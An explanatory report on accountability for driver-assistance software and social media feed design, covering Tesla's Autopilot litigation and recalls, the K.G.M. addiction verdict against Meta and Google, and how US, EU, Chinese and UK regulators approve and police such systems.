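- **A fault that software can control.** Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars in early 2025 because their power steering could fail, and sent them an update to deal with voltage irregularities and stress on a circuit board. Quartz (2026) reports that NHTSA closed its analysis in June 2026. Engineers can test this kind of fix directly, by checking whether the steering still fails.
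- **A mistake in the driving software.** This is harder, because engineers have to show that the car now behaves correctly in situations they haven't tried. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus violations. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo had completed its software remedy, according to CBT News.
- **Misuse by drivers.** An update can add warnings, but it works only if people change what they do. The volunteers in the earlier Tesla field trial quickly learned how long they could ignore Autopilot's reminders.
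- **A limit of the sensors.** Software can warn the driver sooner or refuse to operate in fog. It can't give a camera-only car radar.

An update could therefore be an adequate remedy for Autopilot, but NHTSA would need evidence about drivers' behavior to know whether it was. Tesla could provide some of this evidence fairly cheaply by sending a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its cars a few weeks before the rest, then comparing how long drivers in each half looked away from the road and how often they ignored warnings. There would be too few crashes to compare over such a short period, but a safeguard that didn't change where drivers looked would be unlikely to prevent many of them.

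Because software is easy to update, a company can also weaken a remedy later. The Autopilot recall introduced suspensions for inattentive drivers, but in 2025 Tesla made them easier to avoid by forgiving strikeouts sooner. NHTSA would have to keep checking a software remedy for as long as the company sends updates, whereas a mechanic's repair usually stays in the car.

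## Lawsuits and the company documents they disclosed

Before a civil trial in the United States, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents and data. This process, called discovery, has revealed crash recordings and internal research that companies had not published. Lawsuits are also a form of control, because a company may have to pay damages or agree to change its product to end a case.

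### A fatal crash in Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, was standing beside the Tahoe and died. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, survived with severe injuries.

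Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla in Benavides v. Tesla. Tesla had successfully blamed the driver before, but this time the victims were bystanders. In the earlier case, the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective because it lacked three features: a block on using it on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. They also said Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. Tesla (2025) replied, in a motion to overturn the verdict, that no car in 2019 had all three features. This reply is weak for the first two, since GM had been selling Super Cruise with a driver-facing camera and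 a restriction to mapped highways since 2017, but it is stronger for the third. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, points out that braking for hazards outside the lane would also have made cars stop for phantom threats.

Tesla's best argument is that McGee's own actions caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. The plaintiffs therefore had to convince the jury that he looked away partly because he trusted Autopilot to stop for obstacles. Bainbridge and Koopman warned about this kind of complacency.

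In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages.

### The data that Tesla said it couldn't find

Moments after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" containing its camera and Autopilot data. When the plaintiffs asked for the data in 2023, Tesla said it had searched and found no snapshot. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the plaintiffs got the car's computers back from the Florida Highway Patrol in 2024 and hired a hacker, known online as greentheonly, to examine a copy. He found the data within minutes, along with proof that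 Tesla had received it.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy evidence, and asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against the company without a trial. She refused. Her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) found that Tesla had been negligent, but that there was too little evidence it had acted deliberately. It required Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data. Jurors still heard about the episode, and Tesla says this unfairly turned them against the company.

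Both sides claimed the recovered data helped them. The snapshot shows the car detecting a vehicle about 52 metres away and then a pedestrian at about 35 metres. At 62 mph a car covers about 28 metres a second and needs roughly 45 metres to stop under hard braking. If the Tesla had braked at full force as soon as it detected the vehicle, it might just have stopped in time. A warning at that moment would have come too late, because McGee might have needed 1.5 seconds to react, and the car would have travelled about 42 of the 52 metres in that time.

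The plaintiffs also said the car's radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet (about 107 metres) away. A warning at that distance could have left the driver enough room, since reacting and stopping would have taken about 86 metres. But a car that warned its driver about every stationary object its radar detected would give constant false alarms. Tesla's lawyer argued from the same video that McGee had plenty of time to react if he had been looking.

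### What the appeal could change

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

The court could clear Tesla, order a new trial, or uphold the finding of fault but reduce the punitive damages. Tesla and the states say Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation Tesla owes. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits them to the amount of that compensation.

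| Possible outcome | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total for Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| The award stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages capped at three times compensation | $42.6 million | $127.8 million | $170.4 million |
| Punitive damages limited to the amount of compensation | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.2 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |

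The Chamber of Commerce argues that large awards will make manufacturers abandon new safety technology. That could happen if juries punished companies for offering emergency braking, but the plaintiffs complained about a convenience feature with too few safeguards. A carmaker could respond to the verdict by adding a camera.

Most such cases never reach a jury. Thadani and Siddiqui count at least four cases Tesla had settled before trial by August 2025, and Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports another settlement in September 2026. A settlement pays the family sooner and with more certainty, but it can keep evidence like the Key Largo snapshot out of public view.

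### The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) instead challenged Tesla's marketing. In December 2025 an administrative law judge, who hears disputes involving state agencies, ruled that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled buyers about what the cars could do. The judge recommended suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV adopted the finding but put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before any suspension of sales.

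Tesla had already renamed the more advanced system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and in February 2026 the DMV dropped its threat to suspend sales. The DMV didn't have to prove that either name had caused a crash, so the case provides evidence about misleading marketing but little about how drivers behave.

Tesla's customers have had mixed results with similar complaints. In 2025 an arbitrator awarded one owner a full refund of the $10,600 he paid for Full Self-Driving. But in October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, undid a class action over Tesla's self-driving claims, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*. Tesla had argued that nobody could show every buyer in the class saw the disputed statement on its website (Law360, *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*).

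### The Los Angeles verdict

The first American trial over social media addiction to reach a jury ended on 25 March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court papers as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram at a young age and that the addiction had caused psychological injuries including depression and anxiety. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, both testified.

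The jury found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had designed their platforms negligently and failed to warn users of the dangers, according to KSL's *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict*. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and, after finding that the companies had acted with malice, another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the total was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million.

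In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Both companies appealed in July, as 630 KHOW's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports.

### Design or content?

K.G.M.'s lawyers focused on design because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. If she had sued over a particular video, the companies would have had a strong defence. She argued instead that the apps' design kept her using them whatever was on the screen, and that a platform's design choices are its own conduct.

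The companies replied that this was an attempt to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment, which protects a publisher's right to carry lawful speech. Judge Kuhl rejected these arguments before the trial and again afterwards. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that she had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her as writing that K.G.M.'s harms "flowed directly from that design architecture".

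This is more convincing for some features and harms than for others. Autoplay works the same way whether the next video is about cooking or dieting, and either could keep a child up until 2 a.m. Feed ranking is harder to separate from content because it chooses which posts people see. The type of harm also matters, because a teenager could stay up late watching almost any videos, but a feed that shows her only woodworking is unlikely to make her dislike her body.

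In 2024 the US Supreme Court said that platforms engage in protected expression when they choose posts according to their own content standards, but it expressly left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave. Many engagement-based feeds both apply content standards and respond to behavior. If the California appeals court decides that the design can't be separated from the posts, many similar claims could fail too.

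### New Mexico, the school districts and the states

One day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had engaged in unconscionable trade practices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* (2026), and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. The state's attorney general had accused the company of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children, who faced sexual exploitation there. Basing the case on Meta's own statements about safety gave the state another way around Section 230. The state also didn't need to show that an app had caused a particular child's depression.

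About 1,200 school districts are suing social media companies over what they say they have spent on students' mental health. The first test case, from Breathitt County in rural Kentucky, was due to go to trial in June 2026, but all four defendants settled in May. Together they paid about $27 million, including $9 million from Meta and $2.01 million from Google's parent company, as the Miami Herald's *Social media companies pay $27 million to settle Kentucky school district's lawsuit* reports. Settling with all 1,200 districts at that price would cost more than $32 billion. But the deal covers only Breathitt, and the companies may have paid extra to avoid a trial that would have set a benchmark for the other cases.

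In August, Meta agreed to the $18 billion settlement with 48 states. On 30 October, during jury selection, it settled with the plaintiff in the second Los Angeles test case, which left Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

Of these cases, the states' settlement probably gives outsiders the most influence over the product, because Meta also agreed to take steps to keep younger children off its apps. The K.G.M. verdict didn't require Meta to change anything, and $4.2 million is little for a company that can afford $18 billion. The verdict matters because there are thousands of similar claims. If 2,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the total would be $12 billion.

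### Meta's unpublished study of people who quit

The school districts' lawsuit also revealed a study that Meta had not published. According to a brief that the plaintiffs filed in November 2025, Meta and the survey company Nielsen studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook, in a 2020 project called Mercury. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

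The brief says that Meta then called off further work and told staff that negative media coverage of the company had tainted the result. One employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another compared keeping quiet about it to the behaviour of tobacco companies.

Meta said publicly that it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the people who felt better were those who already believed Facebook was bad for them. This is a reasonable scientific objection, and Odgers made much the same one about the week-long social media detox.

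It is a poor reason to stop the research, though, because a better design can reduce the problem. Allcott and colleagues used a better design in their experiment with Meta that same year and still found a small improvement after people left Facebook. The Mercury result was therefore probably right about the direction of the effect, but the published experiment is a much better guide to its size.

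### How far to trust selected documents

Internal documents can be good evidence because the employees who wrote them usually weren't writing for a court. But lawyers choose which ones to show. If 200 employees discussed a project and five were alarmed, a jury might see only the messages from those five.

Some documents are also more reliable than others. A study's data and methods let outsiders check the result. An employee's comment in a chat may be a considered judgement, a guess or a joke, and a lawyer's summary of that comment is even less reliable. For Mercury, the most useful disclosure would be the full dataset, along with a description of how Meta chose the participants and what the comparison group did.

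A slide from Instagram's internal research, leaked in 2021, read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". That line can mislead on its own, because Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who had already said they felt bad about their bodies. If 40% of girls had said so, one in three of them would be about 13% of all teenage girls, which is still a lot of people. The figure was also based on the girls' own opinions of how Instagram affected them, which are weaker evidence of cause than an experiment.

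Companies select documents too, since they can publish reassuring studies and shelve the rest. If they had to register each study before running it, outsiders would at least know which results were missing. Lawsuits may discourage companies from doing the research at all. If Meta had never run Mercury, it would have had no embarrassing messages about it to hand over, and its lawyers could reasonably advise against running another study like it.

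### What a verdict establishes about cause

A civil jury decides whether a claim is more likely true than not for the people in that case. In Los Angeles, the jury also had to find that the design was a "substantial factor" in K.G.M.'s harms. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from her side, quotes that phrase from the ruling. A substantial factor doesn't have to be the only cause or even the main one, so the jury could accept that K.G.M. had other troubles and still find against Meta.

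Population studies compare groups, so they can't by themselves show whether social media caused one person's depression. Suppose 10% of light users and 15% of heavy users become depressed, and heavy use causes the whole difference. Of every 15 depressed heavy users, five would have been fine with lighter use. If nothing else is known about one of the 15, the chance that heavy use made the difference for her is only one in three. Among the British 14-year-olds, the heaviest users had about double the risk of depression, so the chance would be about one in two. Even that assumes that social media caused the entire gap, which researchers dispute. To decide about one person, a jury has to rely on details such as medical records and testimony.

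A verdict for one plaintiff is weak evidence about the average user, and test cases aren't a random sample. In the Breathitt case, for example, the judge and the parties chose the district together, according to Fortune (2026).

Likewise, Tesla's 33% is the share of blame the jury assigned it for one crash. It doesn't mean that Autopilot causes a third of the crashes in which drivers use it. Juries in two earlier trials, over crashes with different drivers and evidence, had cleared Tesla altogether.

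## Rules for driver assistance

Courts and investigators usually deal with a driver-assistance system after someone is hurt. Regulators can also set conditions before a company sells it, and the United States, Europe and China differ in how much they do this.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | The carmaker certifies its own cars, and no federal standard covers partial automation | An authority tests the system, audits the carmaker's documents and grants type approval | From 2027, a mandatory standard with track tests, road trials and a document review |
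| After sale | Crash reports, defect investigations and recalls | The carmaker monitors its cars and reports to the authority | Recalls, with required data recording to help trace causes |
| Software changes | The carmaker can send them without permission | The authority assesses changes that affect the approval | The carmaker must test updates and clear them with the government |

### Self-certification in the United States

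An American carmaker certifies that each car meets the federal safety standards, which cover parts such as brakes, seat belts and airbags. NHTSA checks some cars later. No federal standard sets out how well partial automation must steer, how it must monitor the driver or which roads it can use. Ford could therefore launch BlueCruise, and Tesla could launch FSD on city streets, without a federal permit.

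NHTSA can still open a defect investigation, using the crash reports it receives under the Standing General Order. But it has to show that a design creates an unreasonable risk, which is harder than showing that a car failed a test. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes a congressman's request that NHTSA find out whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. NHTSA has no required warning time to compare the system with. The NTSB's 2026 recommendations would lead to one only if NHTSA acts on them.

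NHTSA does have a performance standard for crash avoidance. Its 2024 emergency-braking rule requires new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, and to brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision is imminent. They must also brake for pedestrians, both in daylight and in the dark. The original deadline was September 2029. The carmakers' main trade group called the rule practically impossible to meet with available technology, and sued in January 2025.

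Both Fords in the NTSB's BlueCruise investigations were going faster than 70 mph. Under this rule, a new car in the same situation would have to brake, but it wouldn't have to avoid the crash. The rule also doesn't address driver attention.

### What UN Regulation 171 requires

European countries write many of their vehicle rules together under a 1958 United Nations agreement and generally accept each other's approvals. The United States is not a party to the agreement. *UN Regulation No 171* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2024) covers Level 2 systems and came into force in September 2024.

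To get approval, a carmaker gives the authority a description of the system's design and a representative vehicle. The authority audits the carmaker's safety work and tests the car on a track and on public roads. Some requirements apply in every relevant test. Others are worded "shall aim to" because bad weather or an unusual junction could cause any system to fail. A third group is worded "shall be designed to", and inspectors check these requirements mainly by studying the design.

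**Driver monitoring.** The system must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. It must warn a driver who stops paying attention, and stop the car if the warnings don't work. The regulation's introduction accepts the argument that people become complacent and supervise a system less as it gets better. It also acknowledges that monitoring can't directly detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

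Countries have loosened the rules on hands-free use and manoeuvres in stages. A first set of amendments, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), let systems start manoeuvres such as lane changes themselves and omit requests for drivers to put their hands on the wheel. Systems must be designed to follow national traffic rules in the manoeuvres they start, while drivers are responsible for compliance in those they start themselves.

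A UN working party adopted a second set in January 2026 and sent it for a vote in June. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* records that China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and that Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each set added new uses and wasn't meant to fix safety problems. Norway welcomed the better driver monitoring but worried that the wider hands-free use would bring Level 2 too close to self-driving.

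In May the working party also backed the idea of a "highway-like road". GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) defines it as having at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical barrier between opposing traffic, and no junctions or crossings at road level. Norway asked what the safety benefit would be.

**Reporting.** Carmakers must monitor their systems in use. A crash is a "safety-critical occurrence" if the system was on at the time and either somebody needed medical help or the car's airbags or similar devices deployed. "On" includes standby, when the system is not steering, so a crash may still count if the driver has just taken over. But a crash one second after the driver switches the system off would not count. NHTSA includes crashes up to 30 seconds after the system was in use, and Tesla includes them up to five seconds after, so the same crash could be reportable in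 America but not counted in Europe.

### What Tesla asked Europe to waive

FSD does not comply with Regulation 171. Tesla applied instead under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, which allows an exemption for new technology if the carmaker shows that it is at least as safe as the existing rules require. Tesla argues that a neural network doesn't fit rules written for predictable, step-by-step software. It asked for five exemptions:

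1. On highways, FSD could start manoeuvres without asking for hands on the wheel, provided a camera could monitor the driver.
2. It could do the same on all other roads.
3. It could start a manoeuvre even if the monitoring had found the driver inattentive.
4. It could corner harder than the regulation allows.
5. In some cases it could exceed the detected speed limit to match the surrounding traffic.

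The third request is the hardest to reconcile with a system that depends on supervision. In support, Tesla reports that only 2.5% of 513 million North American lane changes followed a driver-monitoring warning within seven seconds, but that is still about 13 million lane changes. Making the car wait for the driver to look up would therefore delay only one lane change in 40. Tesla could fairly reply that waiting is sometimes dangerous, such as when a lane is about to end.

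Tesla's engineers drove 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision that the company attributes to FSD, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Even on town streets, manually driven Teslas in North America have about 0.76 airbag crashes per million miles, so an ordinary driver would more likely than not have gone that far without an airbag crash. The fixed-route tests in six cities are more informative because they covered specific tasks. FSD passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests, and by Tesla's account none of the roughly 77 failures was safety-critical.

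### The Dutch review

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, examined Tesla's FSD Supervised for more than 18 months. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, its staff did over 1,000 test runs and spent more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. They also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with FSD, and checked how Tesla had collected and analysed its figures.

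RDW approved Tesla's FSD on 10 April 2026, for use in the Netherlands only. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must keep their eyes on the road and be ready to steer. RDW first described FSD as safer than other driver-assistance systems because it monitors the driver strictly. By June, RDW called it "at least as safe", which is closer to what the law required Tesla to prove.

RDW also made Tesla report every month instead of every year. By mid-June nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with no "relevant incidents". Going by Tesla's later European figures, manual driving on a similar mix of roads would have produced roughly ten collisions over that distance, and FSD about three. So the Dutch record is good, but either the first users were a little lucky, Dutch roads are safer than average, or some collisions didn't count as "relevant".

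### Recognition and objections

Other EU countries can recognise the Dutch approval without waiting for a vote. ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* reports that Lithuania and Estonia were among the first to do so, in May. Finland followed in November. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* put the total at twelve countries on 2 December, with Italy the latest.

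The most effective objection was that FSD let drivers choose a "speed offset" of up to 50% above the limit. A car could therefore drive at 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street, where it would need more than twice the usual braking distance. Sweden's transport administration, quoted by GoAuto (2026), said this "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits". ETSC argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that the function was illegal. The arguments for the offset, that FSD sometimes misreads a limit and that a car travelling well below the speed of traffic can also cause trouble, hardly justify one as large as 50%.

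Finland's transport agency raised the more basic problem that a hands-free driver has to reach for the wheel, which may already be turning, before correcting a mistake (Traficom, 2026). At 80 km/h, the car travels another 22 metres for each extra second this takes. The agency also looked closely at overtaking on two-way roads, where bends and hills can block the cameras' view. It still took a favourable view of FSD overall and noted that the system often makes safer decisions than people do.

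Critics also want to see the evidence for RDW's claim of a safety benefit. In a letter to ministers, ETSC argued that no public evidence supports the claim, and that independent research has found no benefit beyond that of the crash avoidance EU law already requires. ETSC also noted a June Reuters report that Tesla had shown European regulators misleading safety data. NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reports that RDW denied this. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, accepted that people could doubt Tesla's claim but said it had played no part in the assessment, according to Nieuws.nl's *Karremans zet vraagtekens bij claim Tesla, maar zonder gevolgen* (2026).

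If he is right, the disputed figures don't undermine the approval. Outsiders can't confirm this, though, because RDW treats some of what manufacturers submit as commercially sensitive. A public summary of the test results, including the failures, would help more than another assurance that the review was thorough.

### What the objections changed

Germany offered to back EU-wide approval of Tesla's FSD if Tesla renamed it and capped the speed offset at 10%, according to the Chinese news report *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (凤凰网, 2026). In November, the Dutch regulator RDW approved both changes, and FSD became Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The offset now returns to zero each time the car starts. Drivers must also hold the wheel when driving faster than 130 km/h, according to San Vicente's *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (2026).

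Tesla sent the changes over the air only after RDW had assessed them. RDW decided that the existing approval still applied and informed nine other countries. This prior assessment is the main practical difference from the United States, where Tesla could have made or reversed the same changes without asking a regulator.

ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) notes that EU countries may vote on 15 December 2026. Tesla needs support from at least 15 of them, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Jakobi reports that the European Commission expects further technical changes before the vote, and that the national approvals will lapse after six months if the proposal fails.

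If the vote passes, the Commission has to adapt the general rules, and Traficom expects the technology to be open to every manufacturer after about two years. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* objects that a committee that meets behind closed doors would in effect set policy for all hands-free driving. This is a strong objection to the procedure, regardless of how good Tesla's software is.

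### China after the Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h under partial automation on an expressway in Anhui province when it approached roadworks. The car warned of an obstacle and began to slow, and the driver took over. Within a few seconds the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, and three students died.

In April the industry ministry called in carmakers and told them to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" to advertise driver assistance. It also told them to stop trying out unfinished versions on customers, and to test over-the-air updates properly and get official clearance before sending them. Restricting these terms could reduce drivers' overconfidence, but it would not have given the Xiaomi driver more time to react.

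Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that the new standard, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets separate requirements for systems that stay in one lane, use several lanes, or follow a navigation route. It also covers data recording, how the car communicates with the driver, and user training. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that inspectors will use track tests, road trials and document reviews.

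This structure resembles Europe's, but China is applying it to a much larger existing market. About 70% of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 have partial automation, and more than 30% can follow a navigation route. European authorities could keep FSD off their roads while they tested it, but Chinese authorities have to write rules for systems that millions of people already use, which makes it harder to demand a fundamentally different design.

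### Britain

The United Kingdom runs its own approval scheme but helps write the UN regulations. It allowed hands-free BlueCruise on motorways in 2023. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is mainly about self-driving vehicles, but it also creates offences for marketing that could make people think a driver-assistance system can drive itself.

In May 2026 Britain proposed two additions to Regulation 171, which appear in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). The first would require manufacturers to explain what the car does if the driver stops paying attention halfway through a manoeuvre, and would address much the same problem as Tesla's third exemption. The second would require them to show at least every three years that their safety management still meets the requirements.

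### Standards for failures without a fault

Regulators leave much of the engineering method to technical standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO 26262, the older standard for car electronics, covers malfunctions, such as a sensor that stops sending data. Driver assistance can also contribute to a crash while working as designed, as BlueCruise did in San Antonio and Philadelphia.

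ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard, including foreseeable misuse. Engineers list the situations in which the system's design could be inadequate, then change the design, restrict where the system operates or warn the driver. They also search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of, through road tests, simulation and data from cars in use. They can't prove that they have found them all, so they must argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

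ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for machine learning. It covers how developers choose and check the training data, test the trained model, and watch for problems after release. For instance, if the training recordings contain few stopped cars at night, the developer should be able to find that gap before customers encounter it.

Neither standard sets a pass mark like the 62 mph in the American braking rule. Two companies could follow both standards and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, so the value of their safety work depends partly on whether someone independent examines it. A European authority examines it before approval. In the United States, outsiders may see it only after a crash, through an investigation or a lawsuit.

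### Testing before sale or acting afterwards

The main argument against approval in advance is that delay can lead to deaths that the system would have prevented. Tesla's European figures, adjusted for the mix of roads, imply about seven fewer collisions over FSD's first 24 million Dutch kilometres than with manual driving. If FSD caused that whole difference, each month of review meant more collisions. But Tesla doesn't claim to have shown that FSD caused it, and the independent studies of earlier systems found no clear benefit. If the true effect is close to zero, the delay deprived drivers of some convenience but had little effect on safety.

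Tests before sale also can't reliably find rare failures. Suppose FSD makes a certain dangerous mistake once in 10 million kilometres. The 1.8 million kilometres of European data that RDW used would have an 84% chance of containing no example. The worldwide fleet drives about 1.2 billion kilometres a month, so it would make the mistake about 120 times a month. Monitoring after sale is the only realistic way to find such mistakes. Europe may be worse at learning from them because, as ETSC points out in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), it has no equivalent of the NTSB.

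Inspectors can find other weaknesses without millions of kilometres of driving. With a stopwatch, they could have found that a 0.2-second glance reset Ford's timer, and anyone reading the settings menu could see that FSD allowed speeds 50% over the limit. It makes little sense to wait for crashes before fixing problems like these. A short set of federal tests for driver monitoring would catch many of them without an 18-month review of everything the car does.

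Software updates are a harder problem for advance approval. RDW approved version 2026.3.6, but a day before the decision became public, Elon Musk described a coming version with ten times as many parameters, according to The Next Web (2026). If the software were built from separate modules, an authority could concentrate on the one that changed. But retraining an end-to-end network can alter its behaviour in any situation, so good results at roundabouts with the old version don't guarantee good results with the new one.

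Repeating 3,000 hours of tests for each release would be impractical, but approving every release without retesting would make the first review nearly pointless. A compromise would be to rerun a fixed set of tests, mostly in simulation, and then release the update to a small share of cars while the authority watches the monthly data. Regulation 171 already contains principles for judging whether a simulation is credible enough to use as evidence. The authority would also need to keep some test scenarios secret, or developers could train the network to pass them.

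## Rules for feed ranking

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to look for risks in their own ranking, reduce them and pay an auditor to review the work. The European Commission can then investigate and fine a company that does this badly. No authority tests a feed before launch the way the Dutch regulator tested Tesla's software.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

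Some of the Act's duties apply to nearly all online platforms, and stricter ones apply to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Five articles matter most for feed ranking:

1. Article 27 covers disclosure. A platform must explain in its terms, in plain language, which criteria matter most in its ranking and why, and how users can change them if they can. It doesn't have to publish exact weights, although X now does.
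2. Article 34 covers risk assessment. At least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on its risks, a very large platform must assess its systemic risks. These include illegal content, threats to fundamental rights or elections, and harm to minors or to users' physical and mental wellbeing. The platform has to consider how its ranking contributes to them.
3. Article 35 covers mitigation. The platform must reduce those risks with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, which can include changing the ranking.
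4. Article 37 requires an independent audit every year at the platform's expense. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to adopt the recommendations or explain why it won't.
5. Article 38 requires at least one version of each feed that isn't based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour.

The unprofiled feed that Article 38 requires doesn't have to be the default, so people who never open the settings won't see it. It doesn't have to be chronological either. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and worldwide, so it still depends on engagement, but from other people rather than the user.

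If the Commission suspects a breach, it can demand documents and open formal proceedings. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), about scam advertisements, describes the later steps. The Commission sends the company its preliminary findings, and the company can examine the case file and reply in writing. The Commission also consults a board of national regulators. It can then issue a non-compliance decision and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A company can also end a case by making binding commitments, as TikTok did over advertising transparency in December 2025.

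TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, doesn't publish its revenue, but it reportedly hoped to reach $186 billion in 2025, according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). At that revenue, the maximum fine of six percent would be about $11 billion. The first fine under the Act, against X in December 2025, was only €120 million.

The process is also slow, and the Act sets no deadline for a decision. X received its preliminary findings in July 2024 and its fine 17 months later. At that pace, TikTok would get a decision on its February 2026 findings around July 2027. The DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (2025), published shortly before the X fine, attributed the delays partly to the law's complexity and partly to geopolitics.

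### TikTok and addictive design

The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024. Two years later it preliminarily found that the company had not properly assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalized recommendations could harm users. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

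The Commission also thought TikTok's safeguards were too weak. Users can easily dismiss the screen-time reminders, and parental controls take time and skill to set up. It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its ranking. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

Hardly any of the young adults in the trials of time limits kept to a limit, which supports part of the Commission's case. But a reminder's failure to reduce use doesn't show that the use was compulsive. Night-time use is a more helpful sign than total time, because a teenager who watches videos until 2 a.m. on a school night is losing sleep even if she enjoys them.

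### TikTok and rabbit holes

In its preliminary findings of November 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects to the ranking itself because the feed keeps recommending similar videos even when they are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking.

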